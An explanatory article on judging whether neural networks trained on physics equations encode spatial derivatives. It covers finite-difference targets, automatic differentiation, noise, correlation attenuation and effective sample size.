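# Testing whether a neural network's hidden features encode derivatives by correlating them with finite differences

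## What it means for a network to encode a derivative

Many laws of physics are partial differential equations, which relate a quantity that varies over space and time to its own rates of change. Such a quantity, for example the temperature along a metal bar, is called a field, and u(x, t) is its value at position x and time t. Researchers now train neural networks to solve these equations or to replace the programs that solve them. Some have found values inside the trained networks that rise and fall with a derivative of the field, such as its slope or curvature, although they had not given the networks that derivative as an input. To check for this, researchers usually estimate the derivative from the field's values on a grid and correlate the estimate with the internal values.

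How much a high correlation shows depends on the kind of network, and on what the researcher means by "encodes".

### Two equations and a finite difference

The heat equation is

u_t = a u_xx

Here u is temperature and the subscripts mark derivatives. The derivative u_t is the rate at which the temperature at a fixed place changes with time, u_x is the slope of the temperature profile along the bar, and u_xx is the rate at which that slope changes along the bar, which is the profile's curvature. The constant a sets how fast heat spreads. One derivation in *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) starts from a bar cut into cells of width h. In a short time step, a cell gains heat in proportion to [u(x + h) − u(x)] + [u(x − h) − u(x)], the sum of how much warmer each neighbour is than the cell. For small h this sum is approximately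 h² u_xx. Each cell's temperature therefore moves toward the average of its neighbours' temperatures, and the profile flattens.

Burgers' equation is a simplified, one-dimensional model of fluid flow:

u_t + u u_x = v u_xx

Now u is velocity. The term v u_xx is diffusion again, with the viscosity v in place of a, and it smooths the profile. The term u u_x is advection, which means the fluid carries its own velocity. Where fast fluid is behind slow fluid, the fast fluid catches up and the profile steepens. If v is small, the steepening continues until the curvature is large enough for diffusion to stop it, which leaves a very narrow front, or shock.

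Each of these pieces is a derivative term. The advection term, u u_x, is more complicated because it multiplies the field by its slope. A network with u in one unit and u_x in another would still have to multiply the two to encode it.

A computer usually has the field only at grid points, so it estimates derivatives from neighbouring values. The standard estimate of the slope is the central difference:

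u_x(x) ≈ [u(x + h) − u(x − h)] / (2h)

where h is the grid spacing. Halving h cuts the error to about a quarter. The weights that the formula puts on the left neighbour, the point itself and the right neighbour are −1/(2h), 0 and 1/(2h), and this set of weights is the formula's stencil. The sum over neighbouring cells in the heat derivation, divided by h², is the matching estimate of u_xx.

### Features and correlations

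A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, and training adjusts the weights. A hidden feature is the value of one internal unit, or of one learned combination of units, at each point of the field. It therefore forms a map over space and time, which a researcher can compare with a map of u_xx.

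The Pearson correlation measures how well the two maps match. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1. It is −1 or 1 only when one map is an exact multiple of the other plus a constant, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Researchers usually take the absolute value, since a feature that falls exactly where the derivative rises is just as informative. Scale and offset don't affect the correlation, so a feature can correlate perfectly with u_xx even if its values are a thousand times too large.

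### Four claims

The statement that a network encodes u_xx can stand for any of four claims, in rising order of strength:

1. A hidden feature correlates with the derivative over the points tested.
2. The derivative can be decoded from the layer: a simple regression on all the layer's features (a linear probe) recovers it at points that played no part in the fit. This is implicit encoding. The derivative can be read from the features, though no part of the network bears its name.
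3. The network computes the derivative from its input and uses it, so that its output would change if the computation went wrong.
4. The derivative can be written out as a term of a formula, with a coefficient, and the formula comes from the network. This is symbolic extraction.

A heated bar shows how a derivative can be decodable from a network that never computes it. Take a bar from x = −1 to x = 1, with both ends in a cold bath at temperature zero and an initial profile of cos(πx/2). The exact solution, which the *Lecture notes* derive, is

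u(x, t) = exp(−π² a t / 4) cos(πx/2)

Differentiating this cosine twice multiplies it by −π²/4, so u_xx is about −2.47 u at every point and every moment. A unit that only copies u therefore has a correlation of exactly −1 with u_xx, and a linear probe recovers the curvature without error, even though nothing in the network has compared a point with its neighbours. The difference between copying u and computing u_xx shows up on a bar whose temperature rises in a straight line from end to end, where the curvature is zero everywhere but the unit's value still rises along the bar.

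A feature can also correlate with a derivative that cannot be decoded from it. Suppose a unit switches on inside a shock and off everywhere else. Its value correlates with the steepness of the field, because the field is steep inside the shock. But the value stays the same if the front becomes three times steeper, so a regression on that unit cannot recover the slope.

A derivative can also be fully decodable from a layer in which no single feature correlates well with it, so the four claims do not form a strict hierarchy. Suppose the field is the wave sin(x), and two units hold the neighbouring values u(x + 0.1) and u(x − 0.1). Over a full period, each correlates with the slope at only about 0.10 in absolute value. Their difference, divided by 0.2, is the central difference, which correlates perfectly with the slope.

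A network can compute a derivative without using it. For example, a unit could compute a perfect central difference and pass it on with a weight of zero, so removing the unit would change nothing. Testing whether the network uses a quantity therefore takes an experiment as well as a correlation. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) first look for features whose maps follow a derivative, then remove those features from the trained network and measure the effect on its solution.

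A network can compute and use u_x without containing anything that looks like a formula. It may spread u_x across dozens of units and mix it with other quantities in each. *SPIKE* (Miñoza, 2026) reports hidden features that correlate with u_xx at up to 0.99, but states that this "does not constitute symbolic extraction of derivative terms". It obtains the equation's coefficients from a separate regression on derivatives of the network's output.

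### Features that receive only the value of the field

How much a network can encode about a slope depends first on its input, and there are three cases to consider. In the most restricted case, a feature depends only on the value of u at a single point. The features that Miñoza correlates with derivatives are of this kind. SPIKE adds a side branch to a network that solves the equation, and the branch computes powers of u and a set of learned features from u alone.

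The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that no feature computed from u alone can carry more information about u_x than u does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies the theorem to probes of language models and summarizes it as the principle that processing data can only lose information. For example, a symmetric hump of temperature has u = 0.5 at a point on its left flank, where the profile is rising, and again at a point on its right flank, where it is falling. A feature that depends only on u has the same value at both points, however long the network trains, so it cannot distinguish the rising side from the falling one.

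Such a feature can still correlate with a derivative when the solution itself makes the derivative depend on the value, as in the heated bar. Travelling waves are another example. Patil and colleagues note that in a wave that moves without changing shape, u_x is a function of u alone, which would make a test for derivative encoding nearly circular. Strictly, this requires a front that only rises or only falls, because on a pulse the value can determine the steepness of the slope but not its sign. A front with the S-shaped profile u = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) satisfies u_x = u − u² exactly, so its slope at any point can be computed from u and u² at that point alone.

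The same front shows why probing can be informative even though processing adds no information. Over the whole front, u and u_x have zero correlation, because u climbs steadily while the slope rises to a peak and falls again. A linear probe on u alone therefore fails. Adding one unit that computes u² makes the probe succeed perfectly, although the layer holds no more information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) argues that processed data can be more useful to a reader with limited means, and concludes that ease of extraction is what needs a proper definition. A linear probe for derivatives measures something close to ease of extraction. If it succeeds, it shows that the derivative is available in a simple form, but not whether the network worked it out from the field's shape in space or whether it follows from a relation between u and u_x that happens to hold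 for that solution.

### Networks that receive only coordinates

A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, takes in the coordinates (x, t) and returns an estimate of u at that point. Software differentiates this output with respect to x and t, substitutes the results into the differential equation, and measures how far the two sides are from being equal. For the heat equation, this residual is u_t − a u_xx. Training reduces the residual at thousands of sampled points, along with any mismatch with the initial and boundary conditions, so it needs no solved examples. The derivatives therefore appear in the quantity that training minimises, but no hidden unit is given them or directly trained to match them.

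A standard PINN represents a single solution, for one initial condition. The field's value at x does not, in general, fully determine u_x or u_xx, but the coordinates (x, t) determine u, both derivatives and every hidden feature. The data-processing inequality therefore does not rule out hidden features that encode these derivatives.

In a small PINN the slope is in fact always present in the hidden layer, in a disguised form. Take one hidden layer with features h_k = tanh(p_k x + q_k t + r_k) and an output u = Σ c_k h_k + b, where all the other letters are weights. Differentiating with respect to x gives

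u_x = Σ c_k p_k (1 − h_k²)

The slope of the network's own output is thus an exact function of its hidden features for any weights, even random ones. The slope depends on the squares of the features, so a linear probe is not guaranteed to find it. In practice, though, a wide layer computes so many smooth functions of (x, t) that a probe can often combine them to approximate a smooth target. Patil and colleagues trained PINNs with five hidden layers of 128 units. For the heat equation, linear probes recovered the derivatives almost perfectly from every network they tried, including untrained ones, so training was not needed to make the derivatives decodable. Derivatives were harder to recover at the sharp front of a Burgers solution, and there the probes did clearly better on trained networks than on untrained ones.

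The meaning of "computes the derivative" is also less obvious in a PINN. The network never receives the field, so it has no neighbouring values to subtract. A unit that equals u_x(x, t) is a learned function of position and time that happens to match the derivative. We also cannot run the straight-line test from the heated bar, because a PINN has no input for supplying a different field. Experiments can still test whether the output depends on the feature.

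### Networks that receive the whole field

A surrogate is a trained network that stands in for a numerical solver, usually because it runs much faster. Many surrogates are field-to-field, meaning they take in the whole field at one or more moments and return the field at a later moment. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, 2026) studies Walrus, a field-to-field surrogate with 1.3 billion parameters that Polymathic AI trained on nineteen physical scenarios, from astrophysics to classical fluids. In that study, Walrus receives six successive snapshots of a simulated flow and predicts the next step.

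Such a network has access to neighbouring values, so it can compute a literal difference. This may even be a natural operation for it. A convolution slides a small set of weights along the grid and takes a weighted sum at each position, and the same *Lecture notes* point out that a finite difference is a convolution with weights fixed in advance. A convolutional layer instead learns its weights in training. If those weights become −1/(2h), 0 and 1/(2h), the layer computes the central difference of any field, including fields unlike those in its training data.

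That makes the strongest reading of "encodes u_x" possible and testable, because a researcher can feed in a hump, a ramp or a random field and see whether the feature still follows the slope. But the reading may still be false. A surrogate trained only on slowly cooling bars could predict them well by copying u and shrinking it a little at each step, and its hidden features would correlate with u_xx as strongly as the features of a surrogate that took second differences.

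### Why the distinction matters

The two cooling-bar surrogates would have the same error on familiar bars but quite different errors on new ones, and people often want a surrogate for cases that nobody has simulated. *Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting* (2026) reports that surrogates trained at scale can be highly accurate on cases like their training data and still degrade sharply on unseen equation parameters, forcing terms or combinations of physical effects. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (2026) describes a similar gap for neural operators, which are learned maps from functions to functions. Despite excellent scores on familiar inputs, they may fail badly on new inputs whose energy lies at spatial frequencies that training barely constrained. Miñoza notes that the errors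 of PINNs also tend to grow quickly beyond the time span of training.

Evidence that a surrogate computes u_xx from neighbouring values would be some reason to trust it on a new field, because it would apply the same rule to any field. A correlation between one of its features and u_xx on the training cases is a much weaker reason, because the copying network also has such a feature. Neither is conclusive, because a network can compute the differences correctly and still make errors in a later layer.

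Also at stake is the claim that a network has discovered physics. A PINN is a poor candidate, at least when the equation is known, because its training objective already contains the equation. Finding u_xx inside such a network would show at most that training had an effect, and only if a probe could not recover u_xx equally well from untrained networks of the same shape. A surrogate trained on simulation data alone is a better candidate. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald ask whether Walrus holds the governing relationships or has memorised the data, perhaps usefully, and they worry about reading too much into features merely because they are consistent or sparse. In their review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) distinguish verifying a concept from discovering one. It is usually easy to check whether a network's features match an idea the researcher already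 has, and very hard to find a new concept without one. Correlating features with u_xx is verification, because the researcher chose u_xx before looking.

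## Computing the derivative to compare against

The estimated derivative has errors, which can hide a derivative that the network does encode. The errors can also go unnoticed, because a badly wrong estimate sometimes correlates very well with the true derivative. A researcher has to decide which field to differentiate and how.

### Which field to differentiate

With a PINN, the researcher can differentiate either the network's own output or a reference solution (an exact or high-accuracy solution computed independently of the network). Using the output is more convenient, but it makes the test partly circular. A standard PINN's output u is a weighted sum of the features in its last hidden layer, plus a constant, so a linear probe on that layer recovers u perfectly for any weights, including random ones. Each derivative of u is the same weighted sum of the features' derivatives, so a spurious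 bump in the features also appears in the target. Patil and colleagues take all their targets from reference solutions because a field derived from the output would correlate with the last layer whether or not the network had learned the physics.

The heated bar's true profile is proportional to cos(πx/2). Suppose training fails and the network instead learns sin(πx), which is also zero at both ends. The curvature of this wrong profile is −π² times the profile, so a probe on the last layer recovers the output's curvature perfectly, even though the network's profile has zero correlation with the bar's true curvature.

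A target computed from the network's output answers the narrower question of whether the features follow the slope of the function the network has learned, even if that function is wrong. With a field-to-field surrogate, the researcher can more easily avoid a target that depends on the network's weights by differentiating the input field instead.

A reference solution needs checking too. Patil and colleagues used exact formulas where they existed and a high-resolution solver for the other equations. They compared each numerical solution with one at half the resolution, and the two agreed to within 0.003%. Published references are not always this good. In *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Mikulski and Uhl (2026) found that the Burgers solution supplied with PINNacle, a benchmark for PINNs, differed from the exact solution by 1.33%. Their own PINNs were off by about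 0.5%, so a researcher who trusted the supplied solution would have tested the network against a field less accurate than its output.

### Automatic differentiation

Automatic differentiation breaks a computation into elementary operations with known derivatives and combines those derivatives by the chain rule. For sin(x²), the software evaluates x² and its derivative 2x, then the sine and its derivative cos(x²), and multiplies the two derivatives. Jagtap (2026) explains in *The limits of exactness* that the result has no truncation error from a finite step and is accurate to floating-point precision. PINN training normally uses this method to compute the differential equation's residual.

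To compute a spatial derivative, automatic differentiation needs a program that takes x as an input, such as a PINN or an exact solution written as code. A reference solution stored on a grid can't be differentiated this way. A typical field-to-field surrogate takes in field values at fixed grid points, so differentiating it automatically shows how its output responds to changes in those values, not the slope of the field in space. For stored fields, researchers usually use finite differences.

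Even for PINNs, a common shortcut can give wrong derivatives without any warning. To save time, programmers often differentiate the sum of the outputs over a batch of points, which gives the correct slope at each point only if each output depends on its own point alone. Two common kinds of layer break this condition: batch normalization, which rescales each unit by its mean and spread over the batch, and self-attention, which lets the points influence one another. Mikulski and Uhl measured the resulting error in the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives in each direction. The error was zero for a plain network, as large as the Laplacian itself with batch normalization, and one and a half times as large as the Laplacian with self-attention.

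### Accurate values with poor derivatives

Automatic differentiation gives the exact derivative of the network's function. If that function differs slightly from the physical field, its derivative may differ a lot. Suppose the true field is sin(x) and the network's output is sin(x) + 0.001 sin(30x). The values differ by at most 0.001, but the slopes differ by up to 0.03 and the curvatures by up to 0.9, because each differentiation multiplies the ripple's amplitude by 30. Over a full period, the output's exact curvature has a correlation of only 0.74 with the true curvature.

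In *A derivative-fidelity failure mode in physics-informed neural networks*, Koyamada (2026) looked for this effect by training small networks on the values of sin(x) and exp(x), then computing the networks' derivatives with automatic differentiation. Each function's second derivative has the same magnitude as the function itself, so errors in the two can be compared directly. For sin(x), the best network had a root-mean-square error of 0.002 in the values and 0.023 in the second derivative. For exp(x) on the interval from −2 to 2, one network's errors were 0.005 and 0.85. The second-derivative error was largest near x = 2, where it reached 6.9 and the true second derivative is about 7.4. More training points did not reliably reduce the errors.

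Training never penalised these networks' derivatives, so they are more like surrogates trained on simulation data than like PINNs. A PINN's loss includes derivatives, but only in the combination the equation prescribes and only at sampled points. Jagtap points out that PINNs often fail on problems dominated by convection, where the flow carries the field along, even though every derivative in the residual is exact.

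In *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) fitted 120 physics formulas with three kinds of model. In 356 of the 360 fits, the size of the error's slope was within a factor of two of the geometric mean of the size of the error and the size of its curvature. For any error that dies away at infinity, this mean is an upper limit on the size of the slope. The slope nearly reaches that limit when the error consists of ripples of roughly one wavelength, as in the sine example. Accurate values therefore guarantee accurate slopes only if the error's curvature is also limited. On one formula, even their most accurate kind of model had relative errors of 0.04% in the values, 0.31% in the first derivatives and 1.1% in the second. A Gaussian process, a classical interpolation method, did about equally well, so the growth in error is not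 peculiar to neural networks.

### Truncation error

The error of a finite difference follows from the Taylor series of the field around x:

u(x + h) = u + h u_x + (h²/2) u_xx + (h³/6) u_xxx + (h⁴/24) u_xxxx + …

u(x − h) = u − h u_x + (h²/2) u_xx − (h³/6) u_xxx + (h⁴/24) u_xxxx − …

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the even terms. Dividing by 2h then gives the central first difference:

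[u(x + h) − u(x − h)] / (2h) = u_x + (h²/6) u_xxx + …

Adding the two lines cancels the odd terms. Subtracting 2u and dividing by h² gives the central second difference:

[u(x + h) − 2u(x) + u(x − h)] / h² = u_xx + (h²/12) u_xxxx + …

The leftover terms are the truncation error. They shrink as h², but they also depend on higher derivatives of the field, which are enormous at a shock.

The central difference in the first formula exactly equals the average of the true slope between x − h and x + h, so it averages out any variation in slope within that interval. For a standing Burgers shock in which u falls from 1 to −1, with the viscosity v = 0.01/π that Mikulski and Uhl use, the profile is −tanh(x/(2v)) and the slope at the centre is −157. PINNacle's grid has 101 points between −1 and 1, a spacing of 0.02. With a grid point at the shock's centre, the central difference there is −50, less than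 a third of the true value. One grid point away, the true slope is only −1.2, but the estimate is −25.

Averaging can also help, because the second difference is a weighted average of the curvature over the same interval. For the output sin(x) + 0.001 sin(30x), a second difference with h = 0.2 reduces the ripple in the curvature from 0.9 to 0.002 and lowers the curvature of the main wave by only 0.3%. Here a crude finite difference is much closer to the physical curvature than the network's exact second derivative is.

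*Accurate Differential Operators for Hybrid Neural Fields* studies networks that combine a grid of learned values with a small neural network and tend to have high-frequency noise. For one such network fitted to an image, the gradient direction was off by an average of 28° with automatic differentiation, 7° with finite differences and 4.6° with a local polynomial fit. The comparison somewhat favours finite differences, because the reference gradient came from a Sobel filter, which is a finite difference combined with smoothing. Smoothing helps less when the errors are mostly low-frequency, as they were in SIREN, a network built from sine functions. SIREN had a good gradient but a poor Laplacian, which local fitting only partly corrected.

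### Noise and rounding

Small random errors in the field become large errors in its derivatives. Suppose each grid value has independent noise with standard deviation s. When a formula adds or subtracts independent values, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight. The first difference has weights −1/(2h) and 1/(2h), so its noise variance is

s²/(4h²) + s²/(4h²) = s²/(2h²)

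The second difference has weights 1/h², −2/h² and 1/h², so its noise variance is

(1 + 4 + 1) s²/h⁴ = 6s²/h⁴

For example, take u = sin(πx) on the interval from 0 to 1, with s = 0.001 and h = 0.01. This noise is a thousandth of the field's peak and would be invisible on a plot. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.07 in the first difference, compared with 2.2 for the true slope. It has a standard deviation of 24 in the second difference, compared with 3.0 for the true curvature, so the estimated curvature is almost entirely noise.

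Measured data and simulations that use random sampling have noise of this kind. Rounding has a similar effect on any stored field. In single precision, a value just below 1 can be off by about 3 × 10⁻⁸. With h = 0.0001, dividing by h² turns that into an error of about 3 in the second derivative.

A smaller step reduces truncation error but amplifies rounding error, so a plot of the total error against the step h is V-shaped. Mikulski and Uhl derive the best step for a kth derivative as a constant times ε^(1/(k+2)), where ε is the relative spacing of floating-point numbers. The constant depends on the field. If it is 1, the best step in single precision is about 0.005 for a first derivative and 0.02 for a second. In bfloat16, a low-precision format popular in deep learning, the best step for a first derivative in their test was about 0.3, comparable to the size of the whole domain. Fields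 to be differentiated should therefore be stored in higher precision.

*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) cites the same trade-off as a reason not to use finite differences in training networks. But Mikulski and Uhl found that, at least for PINNs, finite differences with a calibrated step matched the accuracy of automatic differentiation on four benchmark equations.

### How noise limits the correlation

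Independent noise in the target leaves its covariance with a feature unchanged on average. But it raises the target's variance from V, the variance of the true derivative, to V + N, where N is the noise variance. The correlation therefore shrinks by the factor

1 / √(1 + N/V)

This is a special case of the attenuation formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904. In the general case the feature has measurement error too, and the factor is

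1 / √[(1 + N_1/V_1)(1 + N_2/V_2)]

with one noise variance and one true variance for each of the two quantities. A hidden feature read directly from a network has practically no measurement error, so only the target's factor matters.

In the sine example, V is 4.93 and N is 0.005 for the slope, so even a feature exactly equal to the true slope would have a correlation of 0.9995 with the estimate. For the curvature, V is 9.2 and N is 600, so the correlation can be at most 0.12, and R squared, the share of the target's variance that a linear probe accounts for, can be at most 0.015. A researcher who saw these scores would probably conclude that the network encodes the slope but not the curvature, even if it encoded both perfectly.

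Collecting more points makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias, as Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) emphasise in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*. Spearman also proposed dividing the observed correlation by the attenuation factor, but this correction is unstable when the data are noisy. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation from psychology in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

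It is usually better to reduce the noise. In the sine example, using grid points ten steps apart makes h = 0.1 and cuts the noise variance of the second difference by a factor of 10,000. The cap rises above 0.99, and truncation makes the estimated curvature only 0.8% too small. The two kinds of error are equal at about h = 0.14, and truncation error is larger beyond that.

The cap applies only if the feature doesn't share the target's noise. Saccenti and colleagues also model errors common to both variables, which can create a correlation by themselves. This can happen with field-to-field surrogates, since a researcher may feed in a noisy field and differentiate that same field to get the target. A unit that computed the second difference of its input would then have a correlation of 1 with the target, but only 0.12 with the true curvature. The high correlation would be good evidence that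 the unit computes a second difference, but very poor evidence that it follows the physical curvature. Researchers can tell the two apart by computing the target from a clean copy of the field.

### Correlation ignores scale

Truncation error often has much less effect on the correlation than noise does, which makes it easy to miss. For a single wave, u = sin(kx), the central difference is

k cos(kx) × sin(kh)/(kh)

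The last factor is the same at every point, so the estimate is exactly proportional to the true derivative however coarse the grid, unless sin(kh) is zero and the estimate vanishes. With kh = 3, barely more than two grid points per wavelength, the estimate loses 95% of its amplitude, but its correlation with the true derivative is still 1.

When a field has several wavelengths, finite-difference error lowers the correlation, but only slightly. For u = sin x + 0.2 sin 10x and h = 0.2, the true derivative is cos x + 2 cos 10x, and the central difference is about 0.99 cos x + 0.91 cos 10x. The fast component loses 55% of its amplitude. The root-mean-square error is 49% of the size of the true derivative, yet the correlation is about 0.93.

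A feature that matched this estimate exactly would therefore be a poor copy of the derivative, and the correlation would not reveal it. A feature that matched the true derivative would score only 0.93, and could rank below a feature blurred in the same way as the target. When two features' scores differ by a few hundredths, their ranking may reflect the stencil used to compute the target rather than how well each feature encodes the derivative.

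### Checking the target before using it

The simplest check is to recompute the target with h, 2h and 4h. Where truncation dominates, each doubling of h roughly quadruples the error. Where noise dominates, it halves the error of a first difference and cuts that of a second difference to a quarter. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) describes a rule based on this behaviour that shrinks the interval while successive central-difference estimates keep getting closer together and stops before they start to move apart. The correlation with the hidden feature should also be roughly constant over the steps where the target is stable.

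Comparing two stencils is a useful second check, particularly when the grid is too coarse to try a smaller h. The *Lecture notes* reproduce a table of weights for more accurate formulas, including this one for the slope:

[u(x − 2h) − 8u(x − h) + 8u(x + h) − u(x + 2h)] / (12h)

The fourth-order central difference has a truncation error that shrinks as h⁴ on smooth fields. For sin x + 0.2 sin 10x with h = 0.2, it still underestimates the derivative of the fast component by 33%. Its estimate has a 26% root-mean-square difference from the second-order estimate, a clear sign that the grid is too coarse. But the two estimates have a correlation of 0.98, so researchers should compare them by the size of their difference rather than by correlation.

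The comparison should exclude points near the boundary, because a central stencil there would need values from outside the domain. Software often substitutes a one-sided formula, whose error shrinks only in proportion to h. Some code introduces a larger error by wrapping around and taking the missing neighbour from the opposite end. For a temperature that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, with h = 0.01, wrapping gives second derivatives of about 10,000 and −10,000 at the two ends, where the true value is zero. Any hidden unit that behaves unusually at the ends could then appear to encode curvature. Koyamada's results are another reason for caution near boundaries when the target comes from a network's output.

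Finally, the estimated terms should satisfy the equation. For the heat equation, the researcher computes u_t − a u_xx from the estimates and compares its size with that of u_t. Unlike a correlation, this check depends on scale. Suppose a = 1 and the bar's initial temperature is sin x + 0.2 sin 10x. With h = 0.2, the estimated u_xx at the initial time has a correlation of 0.9998 with the true curvature. But its sin 10x component is 29% too small, so if u_t is accurate, u_t − a u_xx is 29% of the size of u_t when it should be zero.

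Checking whether the equation's terms balance is informative only if nothing has forced them to. A solver that uses central differences on the same grid produces fields that satisfy the discretised equation by construction, even where the grid is too coarse for the physics. A surrogate trained on those fields may reproduce the solver's stencil. Automatic derivatives of a PINN's output will nearly satisfy the equation at the training points, because training minimised the equation's residual there. In both cases the researcher needs to compare against a solution computed on a finer grid or by a different method.

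## Measuring the correlation between features and the derivative

Once a researcher has a reliable target, computing the scores takes only a few lines of code, but judging whether a score is high is harder. Chance, the smoothness of the field and the choice of test points can all raise the score, and a network can store a derivative in ways that hardly raise it.

### The two scores

Patil and colleagues evaluate each trained PINN on a grid of 200 positions by 100 times and record every hidden unit at all 20,000 points. They standardise each unit by subtracting its mean over the grid and dividing by its standard deviation. Let z_k(i) be the standardised value of unit k at point i, and let y(i) be the target derivative, standardised in the same way. The Pearson correlation is then the average product over the n points:

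r_k = (1/n) Σ_i z_k(i) y(i)

The best-feature correlation is the largest |r_k| over all the features. Miñoza reports this number for each derivative.

A linear probe predicts the derivative as a weighted sum of all the units,

ŷ(i) = b + Σ_k w_k z_k(i)

and ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

Σ_i [y(i) − ŷ(i)]² + λ Σ_k w_k²

The penalty λ keeps the weights from becoming huge when several units nearly duplicate one another. Standardising the units makes no difference to r_k, but it matters here. Without it, the penalty would fall hardest on units with small values, because they need large weights. The probe's score is

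R² = 1 − Σ_i [y(i) − ŷ(i)]² / Σ_i [y(i) − ȳ]²

where ȳ is the mean of y and both sums run over points that the regression did not use. A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and always predicting the mean gives 0. A probe that does worse than the mean has a negative R².

A high best-feature correlation means that one unit's map is close to a rescaled copy of the derivative. A high R² means that a weighted combination of the units reproduces the derivative at new points. The weights should be the same everywhere. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used probes to recover the internal energy of a simulated layer of turbulent gas from the features of surrogate models. With fixed weights, the average error was 37% at best. It was 22% with weights that could change from one time step to the next, but such a probe may be approximating the physics itself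 instead of reading it from the network.

The best feature's correlation r and the probe's R² are on different scales. A regression on a single feature has an R² of r² on the points used to fit it, so r has to be squared before the comparison. A best feature with r = 0.7 accounts for 49% of the target's variance, while a probe with R² = 0.7 accounts for 70%.

### Picking the best of many features

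If none of a layer's 64 units is related to the derivative and the researcher has n independent samples, each r_k varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. A single unit has a 1.1% chance of landing more than 2.55 standard deviations from zero, but the chance that at least one of 64 independent units does is about a half. The largest |r_k| is therefore typically about 2.6/√n. With 10,000 samples that is about 0.03, too small to be mistaken for a finding. With 20 samples, the exact distribution gives about 0.56.

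Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, derived a limit that the best of p unrelated features is unlikely to exceed by much when p is large:

√(1 − p^(−2/(n−2)))

The limit holds however the features are related, as long as the samples are independent and the target is normally distributed. For 64 features and 20 samples, it is 0.61. Patil and colleagues also decompose each layer's activity into 512 learned directions, called sparse autoencoder atoms, only some of which are active at any one point. For 512 features and the same 20 samples, the limit is 0.71.

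The number of features should include everything the researcher searched. Someone who searches five layers of 128 units and reports the best has searched 640 units, and trying several stencils or training runs adds to the total. Chance also raises the R² of a regression. With 100 independent samples, an unpenalized regression on 64 features unrelated to the derivative has an average R² of 64/99, or about 0.65, on the points used for the fit.

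The remedy is to choose the feature on one set of points and report its correlation on another. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists using the same data for both as circular analysis, or "double dipping". Patil and colleagues choose the best atom on the same held-out points they use to score it, although they apply the same selection to their comparison networks.

### How many independent samples a field contains

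All of this depends on n, and the number of grid points can be a very poor estimate of it. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, found a correlation of 0.95 between the share of marriages held in the Church of England and the death rate over the 46 years from 1866 to 1911. By the usual formula, that is more than six standard errors from zero. Both quantities had drifted downward for decades, so each year's value was close to the last and the 46 yearly observations were far from independent.

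Yule explained the effect with two sine curves a quarter of a period apart, like a sine wave and its slope. Over a full period their correlation is zero. Over a very short stretch both curves are nearly straight lines, so the correlation is close to 1 or −1. For sin x and its slope, cos x, it is still −0.92 over the first quarter of the period. If the domain covered only that quarter, a unit that copied u would seem to encode u_x, and using a finer grid would not fix this.

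Random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, behave similarly. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, cite an earlier result that the Pearson correlation between two independent walks has a limiting variance of 0.241. Its typical size is therefore about 0.49, however many steps the walks have. Xie and Zhu prove that correlating ranks instead of values doesn't solve the problem. Spearman's rank correlation has a typical size of 0.47, but for walks of 2,000 steps, the standard test at the 5% level treats anything above 0.044 as significant. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) extends the result to distance correlation, which also detects nonlinear relationships.

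The formula for r shows where the extra variation comes from. If a feature and a derivative are unrelated, the variance of r is approximately

the average over all pairs of points (i, j) of ρ_z(i, j) ρ_y(i, j)

where ρ_z(i, j) is the correlation between the feature's values at the two points, and ρ_y(i, j) is the same for the derivative. The average includes each point's pairing with itself. When the points are independent, only those n self-pairings out of n² contribute, which gives the familiar 1/n. On smooth maps, every pair of nearby points contributes as well.

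Clifford, Richardson and Hemon (1989) turned this into a test in *Assessing the Significance of the Correlation between Two Spatial Processes*. *SpatialPack* (Osorio, Vallejos and Cuevas, 2016) describes the steps. The researcher estimates the variance of r by grouping pairs of points by distance, then replaces n in the usual t-test with the effective sample size, M = 1 + 1/var(r). Dutilleul's version (1993), in *Modifying the t-test for assessing the correlation between 2 spatial processes*, also accounts for subtracting each map's mean.

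For example, suppose two unrelated maps cover a unit square with 100 × 100 grid points, and in each map the correlation between two points a distance d apart is exp(−d²/(2 × 0.1²)), which falls to 0.61 at ten grid steps. The product of the two maps' correlations, averaged over all pairs of points, is about 0.028, so the 10,000 points are equivalent to about 36 independent samples. A million grid points on the same square would also be equivalent to about 36. The best of 64 unrelated features would typically have a correlation of about 0.4 with the derivative.

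For two time series there is a shortcut, which *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall* uses:

N = n (1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each series with itself one step later. If both are 0.998, 10,000 points give an effective sample size of 20. Some other formulas for effective sample size apply to a different problem. *Effective Sample Size for Functional Spatial Data* (2026) describes a common definition based on the variance of an average, which would give about 19 for the square above. The effective sample size for a correlation depends on both maps, so it can be large if one is rough, even when the other is smooth.

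These formulas assume that a map's statistics are the same everywhere, which is not true of a Burgers solution with one shock. Nearly all the variance of its slope comes from the narrow strip around the shock, so a correlation with the slope depends mostly on what the feature does there. In such cases, an effective sample size is only a rough guide.

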